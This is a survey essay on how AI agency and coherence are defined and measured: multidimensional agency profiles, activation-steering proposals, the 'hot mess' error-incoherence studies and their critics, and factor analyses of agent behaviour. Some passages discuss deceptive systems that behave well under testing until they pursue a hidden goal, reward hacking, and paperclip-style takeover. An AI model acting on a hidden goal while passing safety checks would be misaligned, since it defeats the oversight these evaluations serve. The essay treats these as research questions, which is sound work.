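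The second reason counts against a yes-or-no property but not against a graded score, which could distinguish any number of systems. But a score can't show that one system has more autonomy while another plans further ahead. Dung still gives "A has more agency than B" a literal meaning. It is true if A is at least equal to B on every dimension and higher on at least one (dominance with ties allowed).

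In Dung's account, the other four dimensions all require minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moves at random may affect the world without anyone's help, but he doesn't count this as real independence because the robot has no goals to pursue. He considers the other four conceptually independent of one another, so a goal-directed system could be high on any of them and low on the rest. If each dimension is either present or absent, his account allows 17 of the 32 combinations, one with no dimensions and 16 with goal-directedness plus any selection of the other four. Dung does not claim that the dimensions are statistically independent, and he expects advanced planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence.

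Some of the dimensions seem less unified than Dung assumes. A language model meets most of the requirement for high autonomy because it learns almost everything it does from data, but it fails the minimal test for autonomy because it waits for a prompt. A scripted video-game character passes that test without learning anything. The ability to start acting without a prompt, which Laplane's patients had lost, is therefore separate from the ability to learn.

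Dung and Ngo also define planning differently. Dung counts sensitivity to useful intermediate outcomes as planning only if the system learned it, so that planning involves some flexibility. A chess program with hand-written rules could compare thousands of sequences of moves and not meet this definition, though it would clearly plan in Ngo's sense.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel based the profiles in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* on seven definitions of AI agents from computer science. They found some form of autonomy, efficacy and goal pursuit in all seven. Generality was not explicit in every definition, but they included it because it matters in debates about advanced AI. They adapted their autonomy scale from the levels of automation for cars.

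| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task by itself | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks while a person stands ready to take over | One goal that takes a complex sequence of actions | A group of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
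| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Creates its own goals without limit | All domains of human thought |

Efficacy also runs from 0 to 5, from a system that can only observe to one with comprehensive control of a physical environment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy because it chooses its own moves, although people start the games and handle technical problems. It gets 1 for efficacy because it can change only a simulated game, 2 for goal complexity because reaching its one goal takes a long sequence of moves, and 1 for generality.

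ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, gets 2 for autonomy because people have to start each task and check the answers. It also gets 2 for efficacy because it affects the world only by influencing its users. It gets 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality because it can handle complicated requests on many subjects.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools could operate a computer and carry out long sequences of actions. It scores 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy because it drives itself and only occasionally needs remote help. It scores 4 for efficacy because it moves through real traffic, where mistakes may be impossible to undo. It scores 4 for goal complexity because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort, but 2 for generality because it only drives.

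By Dung's rule, Claude has more agency than AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and Waymo has more than AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked without weights. Adding up the levels would put Waymo first with 14, ahead of Claude with 13, ChatGPT with 10 and AlphaGo with 7. But if generality counted twice, Waymo and Claude would tie at 16.

Two of the four dimensions, goal complexity and generality, largely measure capability. The levels of goal complexity describe what an agent is able to pursue, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating them from the length of the tasks an agent can reliably complete. Generality describes the range of tasks an agent can do. A system could rate highly on both even if it seldom used these abilities.

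Waymo's cars are still on the road, but newer systems have replaced the other three. A coding agent at the end of 2026 would probably get 4 for autonomy, because it can finish a whole job within its permissions. It would also get 4 for goal complexity, since it divides the job into parts, orders them and revises them. It can also interpret vague requests, a level 5 ability, but it doesn't create its own goals without limit. The models behind such agents work in most domains of human thought, so 4 also seems right for generality.

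Efficacy is harder to rate because the scale covers only simulated environments, physical ones and those where people carry out the agent's suggestions. A company's live database is none of these. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by whether changes last, whether they can be undone and how they affect others. A live database is closer to the physical world than to a simulation by those standards, so an agent with broad access to it should get about 4.

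None of these ratings measures whether the agent would do anything if left alone. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for behaviour during a task and once for behaviour between tasks. Claude Code, a coding agent running Sonnet 4.6, averages 2.29 during tasks, when it edits files and runs code without step-by-step instructions. It averages 0.57 between tasks, all of it from runs that users have scheduled. Presgraves proposes removing every prompt, schedule and outside event to see whether any activity continues. An agent can therefore rate 4 for autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and still stop completely when nobody gives it work.

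### What tools change and what they don't

Suppose a bank has a language model that recommends trades to its staff, and then lets the same model make the trades itself. The model's efficacy rises sharply, but the model is unchanged and favours the same outcomes as before. Dung gives the human example of people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes. They have very little efficacy but can still have goals, plans and reasons.

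Efficacy and goals come close to passing Sternberg's test for separate traits. An engineer can change what a system can affect by adding or removing a tool, and can change its goals by training it further with the same tools. The separation is imperfect because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale includes how much control the system achieves, and a more skilful model achieves more control with the same tools.

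Other traits depend on both the model and its deployment. Dung observes that a chatbot that can't carry information from one conversation to the next has very limited long-term planning. Giving it a file for notes might let it continue a project for weeks, but this wouldn't show that distant outcomes had started to matter to it. A developer who measured only the length of its projects couldn't distinguish that change from an improvement in memory.

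Tools can also reveal a tendency the model already had. A model inclined to delete whatever gets in its way can't show this until it has tools that let it delete things. Testing a model without tools therefore profiles a different system from the one its customers will use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment, since new tools, memory or a much larger number of users can change the profile.

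### A proposal for sliders inside the model

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph propose measuring and adjusting traits inside the model. Preference rigidity means keeping the same preferences and ways of deciding whatever the task. Independent operation means going ahead on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking a person. Goal persistence means continuing to pursue a goal by trying other approaches when obstacles arise, so it includes some flexibility.

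The method adapts earlier work by Yida Chen and colleagues on how a chatbot represents its user. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect the age, gender, education and economic status that the chatbot attributed to the user. They could then change these representations and alter the chatbot's answers. Boddy and Joseph would do something similar for each trait:

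1. Use scenarios with several steps to train one probe to read the level of the trait, and another to find the direction in which internal activity changes as the trait increases.
2. Let an operator set a target level between −1 and 1.
3. While the model runs, shift its activity along that direction until the first probe's reading matches the target.

At selected layers of the network, the shift is

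new activity = old activity + α × direction

where α controls its size. Boddy and Joseph would choose the units so that α = 1 moves the reading by one standard deviation on a set of calibration tasks.

Boddy and Joseph haven't reported building the proposed sliders or testing them on any model, and they say the approach needs empirical validation.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would work as smoothly as the earlier method. Representing a user's age helps a chatbot predict what the user will say, but the chatbot may have no comparable representation of its own persistence. The reading could also reach its target without the behaviour changing. And the directions for two traits may overlap. If the directions for persistence and rigidity have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving the model one unit towards persistence also moves it 0.6 units towards rigidity.

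If the sliders did work, they would provide unusually direct evidence that the traits are causally separable. Researchers could lower persistence and check whether rigidity, independence and performance on short tasks stayed the same. Boddy and Joseph imagine an agent for critical infrastructure with low rigidity and independence but high persistence, and a research assistant with more independence. A single agency score could not specify either design. Yet Boddy and Joseph also propose a legal limit on overall agency, without explaining how regulators would combine the three traits to set that limit.

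### How much the lists disagree

More recent lists still differ in which dimensions they use. Lassiter and Bent keep the five from Bent's earlier paper: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Presgraves has seven, including social agency, creative agency and self-awareness. Wilson and colleagues use intentionality, rationality and explainability. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) uses intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation, and looks for each in the person, the AI and the two together. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes a six-property model in which a system needs a goal, perception and action to have even minimal agency.

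Most of these lists include a trait related to goals, but they define it differently. Chan and colleagues look for behaviour that seems to serve a measurable objective. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate how complex the goal is, Boddy and Joseph rate how firmly the system sticks to it, and Presgraves rates how far the system sets its own goals. A program that always plays to win at Go would rate highly on Chan and colleagues' criterion and poorly on Presgraves's.

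Researchers also reach different conclusions about the same system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at 2 out of 5 for both autonomy and efficacy. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy, because it needs a prompt, and that language models without tools lack minimal efficacy. He would still call them agents in a minimal sense, because they have the goal of predicting text accurately. Bent would not, because a simple chatbot does none of the three things Bent requires of an agent: have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions.

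People who agree on a dimension may still disagree on how to measure it. The measures of environmental interaction that Lassiter and Bent collect include an index of tool use. It gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with six good uses, two misuses and two missed tools in ten opportunities scores (6 − 2 − 1) / 10 = 0.3. A clumsier agent with the same goals would score lower, so the index mostly measures capability.

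Presgraves' results show how misleading an average can be. During tasks, Apple's Siri averages 1.71 and ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro averages 1.57. ChatGPT's underlying model is far more capable, but Presgraves rates the product, and Siri gets one more point for interacting with its surroundings. He considers the separate scores more meaningful than the averages. Other people still need to check the scores, since he did all the ratings alone, mostly from public documents. He also developed Airi, the companion system with the highest scores. He admits that he created the scale alongside the systems he first used it on, so a high score may partly reflect how well the scale fits those systems.

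### Whether convenience decides the dimensions

There are so many lists that researchers may be choosing whatever dimensions suit them. Dung partly acknowledges this. He defends his five dimensions by their usefulness, and leaves open whether they are useful because they capture what agency really is or whether usefulness is all we should ask for. Boddy and Joseph chose the three dimensions they found most often in the literature, and wanted ones that existing techniques could work with.

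Different purposes arguably need different dimensions. On Dung's account, intentionality may matter for whether an AI system deserves moral consideration, since a being that can reflect on its interests and endorse them arguably cares about them. He finds its relevance to catastrophic risk unclear, but thinks autonomy and efficacy plausibly matter for that risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise connect each of their dimensions to a decision for regulators. Autonomy affects how closely to monitor a system, efficacy how strict the safety requirements should be, goal complexity how hard it is to check the system's aims, and generality whether rules for one industry are enough.

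Different purposes justify having several lists of dimensions, but not every item on them. Whether the traits grouped under one dimension occur together depends on the systems, whatever the list is for. For example, a measure of autonomy that combines initiating action with learning will mislead a regulator who wants to know whether an agent might act while nobody is watching, because a system can do either without the other.

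Different raters should therefore also give the same system similar scores on a dimension, the dimension's components should mostly rise and fall together, and the scores should predict behaviour that the raters didn't use to assign them. Presgraves says that agreement between raters on his scale is unknown, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that choosing and validating measures for theirs remains a major task. Until someone does this work, the profiles are better as checklists of what to investigate than as measurements.

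Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the idea of profiling an AI system's agency. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines, rather than something an individual system has more or less of, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the situation. They criticise Chan and colleagues for writing about "increasing agency", and warn that such language could help companies shift blame onto their products. Chan and colleagues had anticipated this concern. They keep agency separate from responsibility, and point out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

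Timaite and Castelle's argument is more convincing about the word "agency" than about the individual traits. For example, whether a program can transfer money without a person's approval depends on what the bank allows, not on whether anyone regards the program as an agent. That trait belongs to the arrangement between the program and the bank, so inspecting the model alone would not reveal it.

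## Whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable

An AI that turned the Earth into paperclips would need to be very coherent, since all its parts would have to keep to one purpose through years of obstacles. People are the most intelligent animals we know of, yet they abandon plans, want incompatible things and undermine themselves. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google, suspected that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherently it tends to behave, which he called the "hot mess theory of intelligence".

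If Sohl-Dickstein is right, advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to take over the world. He also expects incoherence to be easier to notice, because an incoherent system makes strange mistakes at every stage of its development, whereas a system that coherently pursues a slightly wrong goal may cooperate until its goal conflicts with ours.

### Ranking sixty animals, people, institutions and models

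Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying 14 acquaintances, who all had or were working towards a PhD. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, including one of the list-writers, sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

The question about intelligence was about what an entity could do, however badly it used its abilities. The question about coherence had three wordings: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well its behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself.

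Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence among living creatures, among institutions and among machine-learning models. Models also ranked far lower for coherence than living creatures of similar intelligence. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, though they largely agreed about intelligence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had understood the coherence question differently. He also suggested that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of its actions.

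Even if the ranking is accurate, it is not very reassuring. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that the US Congress ranked among the least coherent institutions, and argues that it would still seek resources and influence if it had the power to achieve almost anything. In a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter noted that the reassuring conclusion needs an extra premise, that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. The survey itself counts against this premise, because it ranked people among the least coherent living creatures, yet people have driven many other species to extinction.

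Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipated this objection. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Suppose one system has 100 units of capability and applies half of them coherently, while its successor has 1,000 and applies a fifth of them coherently. The successor is much less coherent, but its effectiveness has risen from 50 to 200.

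### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the correct result and the model's average result, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Then

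error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes are entirely random.

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.36. Its error is 0.40, and its error-incoherence is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. A better model has a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.019. Its error is 0.02, a twentieth as large, but its error-incoherence is 0.019 / 0.02 = 0.95. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the total error falls.

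The formulas are simpler for a test that a model either passes or fails. If it passes in a fraction p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. A model that passes 27 times out of 30 has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while one that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0. The second model might be pursuing some other goal or might be unable to do the task, but its error-incoherence is 0 in either case.

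Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. These models were recent in the summer of 2025 but are now far behind the best. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects. They also worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with automatic tests to check each solution. Other questions concerned safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

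The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or problem. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each. The variance on these two benchmarks therefore includes sensitivity to the choice of examples and randomness in how a model produces text.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. This could have happened because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the model's median reasoning length for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

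When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a higher limit gives a model more opportunity to correct its mistakes. The fall was small compared with the rise in error-incoherence when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

The effect of model size on coherence depended on the difficulty of the question. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes within each group. Larger models had lower error in every group. On easy questions their errors were also more consistent, but on the hardest ones variance fell more slowly than bias as size increased, so error-incoherence rose.

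Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by taking small steps downhill. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

This experiment measures variance across starting points, not across repeated attempts at one task, which makes it slightly different from the others. The networks always chose their most probable output, so a network that started twice from the same point would take the same path.

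Combining several attempts reduces variance, as statistical theory predicts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. In the earlier example, averaging nine attempts would reduce the variance from 0.36 to 0.04, and error-incoherence from 0.90 to 0.50. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't use it to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

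### Disputes about the findings

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, RobertM accepts the finding about longer tasks but objects to how the paper presented the effect of model size. The abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but RobertM thought larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. With Gemma 3, another model family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

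One of the researchers replied that two of the three settings in their main comparison showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence, and that the third was mixed. But the two clear cases were Sohl-Dickstein's survey and the small networks trained to walk downhill. Only the mixed setting measured language models answering questions. So the evidence supports the hot mess theory less well than it supports the researchers' more cautious claim that greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

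A commenter considered even the finding about longer reasoning trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean higher error-incoherence, since mistakes can be consistent. If a model passes a difficult test in 40% of attempts and an easier one in 60%, its error-incoherence is 0.4 on the difficult test and 0.6 on the easier one. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence did rise along with error as the number of actions increased.

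Another critic raised a better objection to the comparison between attempts at the same question. On some questions, a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while longer arguments can make several plausible. For example, a short calculation might lead most attempts to the same tempting wrong answer, while longer calculations run into complications that lead to three others. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, and the result would reveal little about the model. The correlation would still help predict when a model's failures will be erratic, but it wouldn't show that long reasoning makes them erratic.

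### Whether the results apply to superintelligent systems

RobertM mainly objected that the paper used a technical definition of incoherence to draw conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. He imagined a model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it is highly incoherent by the paper's definition, but he didn't see why this should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals contrary to ours. By the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

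One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken model but defended the reassurance. If a model's errors are mostly variance, any goal it pursues without being trained to is likely to differ between copies and change over time. That would make it harder for many copies to carry out one harmful plan together.

Another commenter observed that varied behaviour can be optimal. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move with equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. A researcher who compared the player's moves with a single "correct" move would count this variation as noise. The objection doesn't affect Hägele and colleagues' exam questions, which have right answers, but it makes the measure harder to apply to negotiation, competition or creative work.

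Deceptive systems cause a more serious problem. RobertM argued that the paper assumes them away, and one of the researchers replied that a deceptive system fits the framework well, since it consistently brings about the wrong outcome, so its errors are bias. This is true once the system acts on its hidden goal, but while it is still pretending, its only errors are accidental. If it answers a safety question correctly in 99% of tests and slips at random in the rest, its error-incoherence on that question is 0.99. The figure drops to 0 if the system later does the wrong thing every time, but that is too late to serve as a warning.

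The researchers also argued from the mathematics of dynamical systems, whose state changes step by step according to a rule. Only a vanishingly small share of all such systems optimise a fixed objective, so they thought we shouldn't expect AI to become one that does without considerable effort. RobertM, quoting an answer by Claude, replied that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet developers train them successfully. One of the researchers agreed and said this was the point, since developers have to work for every property they want. That seems right, but companies are working hard to make AI systems pursue tasks effectively, and we can't tell from the argument whether they will manage this before they learn to give those systems the right goals.

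A commenter who partly defended the paper argued that erratic failures are some evidence against the possibility that an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such an AI would competently pursue the wrong goal, and since it would know which action served that goal best, it would usually have no reason to vary its behaviour. The commenter called this evidence extremely weak for much more capable systems.

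Two of the researchers conceded part of the criticism in replies under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and the other apologised for a hastily written blog post. The post originally called the results "evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. The revised version calls them "a piece of evidence" and no longer lists a shift in alignment priorities as an implication, though it still recommends worrying relatively more about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

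Hägele and colleagues continue to defend extrapolating from measured trends. Trends in the total error of small models have often predicted the performance of much larger ones, and one of the researchers expects trends in the parts of that error to be a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments. But their tasks all had well-specified goals, and they warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias may come to dominate as a system's other errors disappear. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal could therefore fail consistently even if every trend in their paper continued.

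### Several things called coherence

One of the researchers blamed much of the confusion on the word "coherence" and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The group settled on "error-incoherence", though the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses "incoherence". The new name helps because people in the debate were discussing several different properties.

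Consistency across attempts is only one of the traits called coherence. A commenter on RobertM's post noticed that Sohl-Dickstein's survey had combined two others. The first two wordings of its question suggest an entity with a simple, well-defined aim, so a thermostat counts as more coherent than Google. The third wording concerns parts that work against each other. Someone who keeps making and breaking the same resolution is incoherent in this way, because what they do one week undoes what they did the week before.

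An agent can have simple goals without its parts working well together, and the reverse is also possible. A person might have one simple aim and repeatedly sabotage it, while a company might have hundreds of unrelated aims without any department hindering another. More intelligent agents can handle more complicated goals, so it would be no surprise if goals became less simple as intelligence increased. A decline in how well an agent's parts work together would be more interesting, but we can't tell from the survey which of the two its raters had in mind. Capability and internal conflict could also grow together. Another commenter judged that Google is more capable than it was with ten employees but less well coordinated.

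Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide newer evidence on consistency across attempts. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

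Their measure includes successes as well as errors. For an agent that succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs,

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a new model raises the success rate on a task from 0% to 80%, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. Some of the apparent lack of progress may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time.

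### Whether models have coherent preferences

Researchers have also tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The probability of a cycle fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. These results are the clearest evidence that some form of coherence increases with capability.

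Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices shows much. They took 100 of the outcomes from that research and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For instance, if a model prefers curing a mild illness to some other outcome, it should also prefer curing a serious illness to that outcome. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, and counted the cases in which a model never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

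| Model | Fully ordered choices without reasoning | Fully ordered choices with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the middle-sized one did best both with and without it. The test is very strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because one small dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. A model with a 5% chance of an accidental dip at each of the six steps would pass only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74), so the scores don't measure the share of a model's values that are coherent. The strictness doesn't explain why the largest model did worse than the middle-sized one, unless the largest model's choices were also noisier.

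Stated preferences may also have little to do with what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the choices of seven recent models, and the rankings predicted about 94% of held-out choices. A model with nine billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, so recent models may have little room to improve on this measure. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so an agent could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not work towards the ones it ranks highest.

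The studies disagree less than they first seem to, because they measure different things.

| Evidence | What it measures | Change with greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein's survey | Opinions about simple goals and internal conflict, combined | Decreases |
| Hägele and colleagues, language models | Consistency of errors across attempts | Increases on easy questions, stays level or decreases on hard ones |
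| Hägele and colleagues, small networks | Consistency of errors across starting points | Decreases |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency of success or failure across attempts | Changes little |
| *Utility Engineering* | Absence of cycles and fit to one ranking | Increases |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases | No steady trend |

### Keeping to one purpose within an attempt

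None of these studies directly measures whether an agent keeps the same goal throughout a task, although the paperclip scenario depends on this more than on anything else in the table. Keeping the same goal within a task is separate from being consistent across attempts. Over repeated runs, an agent that chose a different goal each time but pursued it steadily would look incoherent, while an agent that drifted from its instructions in the same way every time would look coherent.

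The length of the tasks that agents can complete comes closer to measuring coherence, and several of RobertM's commenters thought its growth made the hot mess theory implausible. An agent could hardly finish a week's work if it kept changing course. The researchers can accept this, because they claim only that the remaining failures on long tasks tend to be erratic.

Another LessWrong post suggests three possible causes of those failures. An agent may read an important instruction early on and lose track of it after thousands of words of other work. It may never learn of a danger because it doesn't check or ask. Or it may understand the situation fully and still choose badly because its values are wrong. The post argues that error-incoherence mixes these three failures, and predicts that lost instructions account for most of the rise in error-incoherence on long tasks.

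The measure, however, counts consistent errors as bias, including those of an agent that never checks or whose values are wrong in the same way each time. These failures add to variance only if they happen on some attempts and not others. Distinguishing between them is still useful, because each needs a different remedy and a change in error-incoherence can't show which remedy is working.

The post also proposes a way to tell the failures apart but reports no results. Researchers would rerun tasks that an agent had failed, repeating the important instruction just before the crucial decision. If the agent then acted correctly, it had probably lost track of the instruction. On the remaining tasks, they would prompt it to look for more information before acting. Failures that persisted after both changes would be the most likely to come from wrong values. The repeated instruction resembles the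 outside prompts that Laplane's patients needed before they would act.

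## Whether traits vary together across language-model agents

Most studies of coherence measured one or two properties, often in only a few models. To find out whether several traits vary together, researchers need many measurements of many models and a way to work out how many separate traits those measurements reflect. The usual method is factor analysis, which psychologists have long used to study intelligence and personality.

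### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between measures. A measure's loading on a factor is how strongly the two correlate. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations, the correlation between any two measures should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if coding has a loading of 0.9 and mathematics 0.8, the two should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

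Suppose that coding correlates with mathematics and chattiness correlates with politeness, but neither coding nor mathematics correlates with chattiness or politeness. Explaining this pattern takes two factors, because a single factor that linked both pairs would also link coding with chattiness. Researchers usually keep a factor only if it accounts for more of the variation than they would expect from a factor in random data.

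They then rotate the factors, which is like turning the grid lines on a map while the towns stay where they are. Rotation makes the factors easier to name without changing how well they fit the data as a whole, but it does change how much of the variation each factor explains.

When every measure loads strongly on the same factor, researchers call it a general factor, but this doesn't show that a single mechanism is at work. Among children aged 4 to 14, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. The amount of computation used in training could produce correlations among language models' traits in the same way. If coding and factual knowledge each correlate at 0.8 with computation and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Among models trained with equal computation, the correlation would be zero. Developers also use similar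 data and methods and release several versions of each model, so a sample of 80 models provides far fewer than 80 independent cases.

### Planning and deliberating in 80 models

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, applied factor analysis to agents' behaviour rather than their abilities. They gathered 345,667 public records of agents at work. After removing unsuitable records and limiting how many came from any one combination of model, task and software, they had 27,803 runs by 80 models on 12 kinds of task. A language model labelled each step with behaviours such as planning, reasoning or executing. The researchers used these labels to calculate 211 features, such as how often a model planned and how often planning followed an action. They obtained another 107 features with software that counts kinds of words.

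The researchers adjusted the 318 features for the task and the control software, then filtered them with three tests. The first required a model to show a similar level of the feature in different runs of the same kind of task, which left 179 features. The second required differences between models to carry over to some extent from one kind of task to another, which left 118. The third required models to differ enough from one another on the feature, which left 79. Of these, 31 described actions and 48 described wording, and the researchers analysed the two groups separately.

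| Factor | Group | Variation explained | What a high-scoring model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Actions | 43% | States its next move at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Actions | 35% | Analyses what it has just seen before acting |
| Talkative | Wording | 28% | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Wording | 19% | Writes as if working alongside the reader |
| Energetic | Wording | 17% | Narrates its own checking, with enthusiasm |
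| Absolutist | Wording | 7% | Uses words such as "never" and "always" |

To check that no single kind of task was responsible, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind each time. The two action factors reappeared every time with almost the same loadings. The wording factors were less stable, and only half of the repetitions produced exactly four.

Stating a plan and deliberating between steps therefore fall on separate factors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.0 standard deviations above average for planfulness and 1.1 below for deliberation, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.9 below average for planfulness and 3.1 above for deliberation. Each model scored higher than the other on one factor, which is the pattern Shallice looks for in patients. Newer models also tend to score higher for planfulness but slightly lower for deliberation.

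The separation is weaker than the table suggests, however. Zhao and colleagues used a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated, so the analysis could not have shown that planfulness and deliberation go together. The features behind them do. The share of a model's behaviour that consists of planning has loadings of 0.78 on planfulness and 0.53 on deliberation, and the share that consists of reasoning has loadings of 0.30 and 0.95. With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two measures is the sum of the products:

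0.78 × 0.30 + 0.53 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74

The full set of published loadings implies that, before rotation, one large factor would account for about 70% of the variation in the action features and a small second factor for about 8%. The large factor may partly reflect how much a model writes at each step. The labelling model could identify up to three behaviours per step, so an agent that wrote more would tend to collect more labels of several kinds.

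The labels are also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's labels with one person's for 56 steps. The model labelled 22 steps as planning and the person labelled 11, and for reasoning the counts were 18 and 8. Across all behaviours, agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A labelling model that makes the same mistakes everywhere could still produce stable differences between agents, so the stability of the factors doesn't show that they are named correctly.

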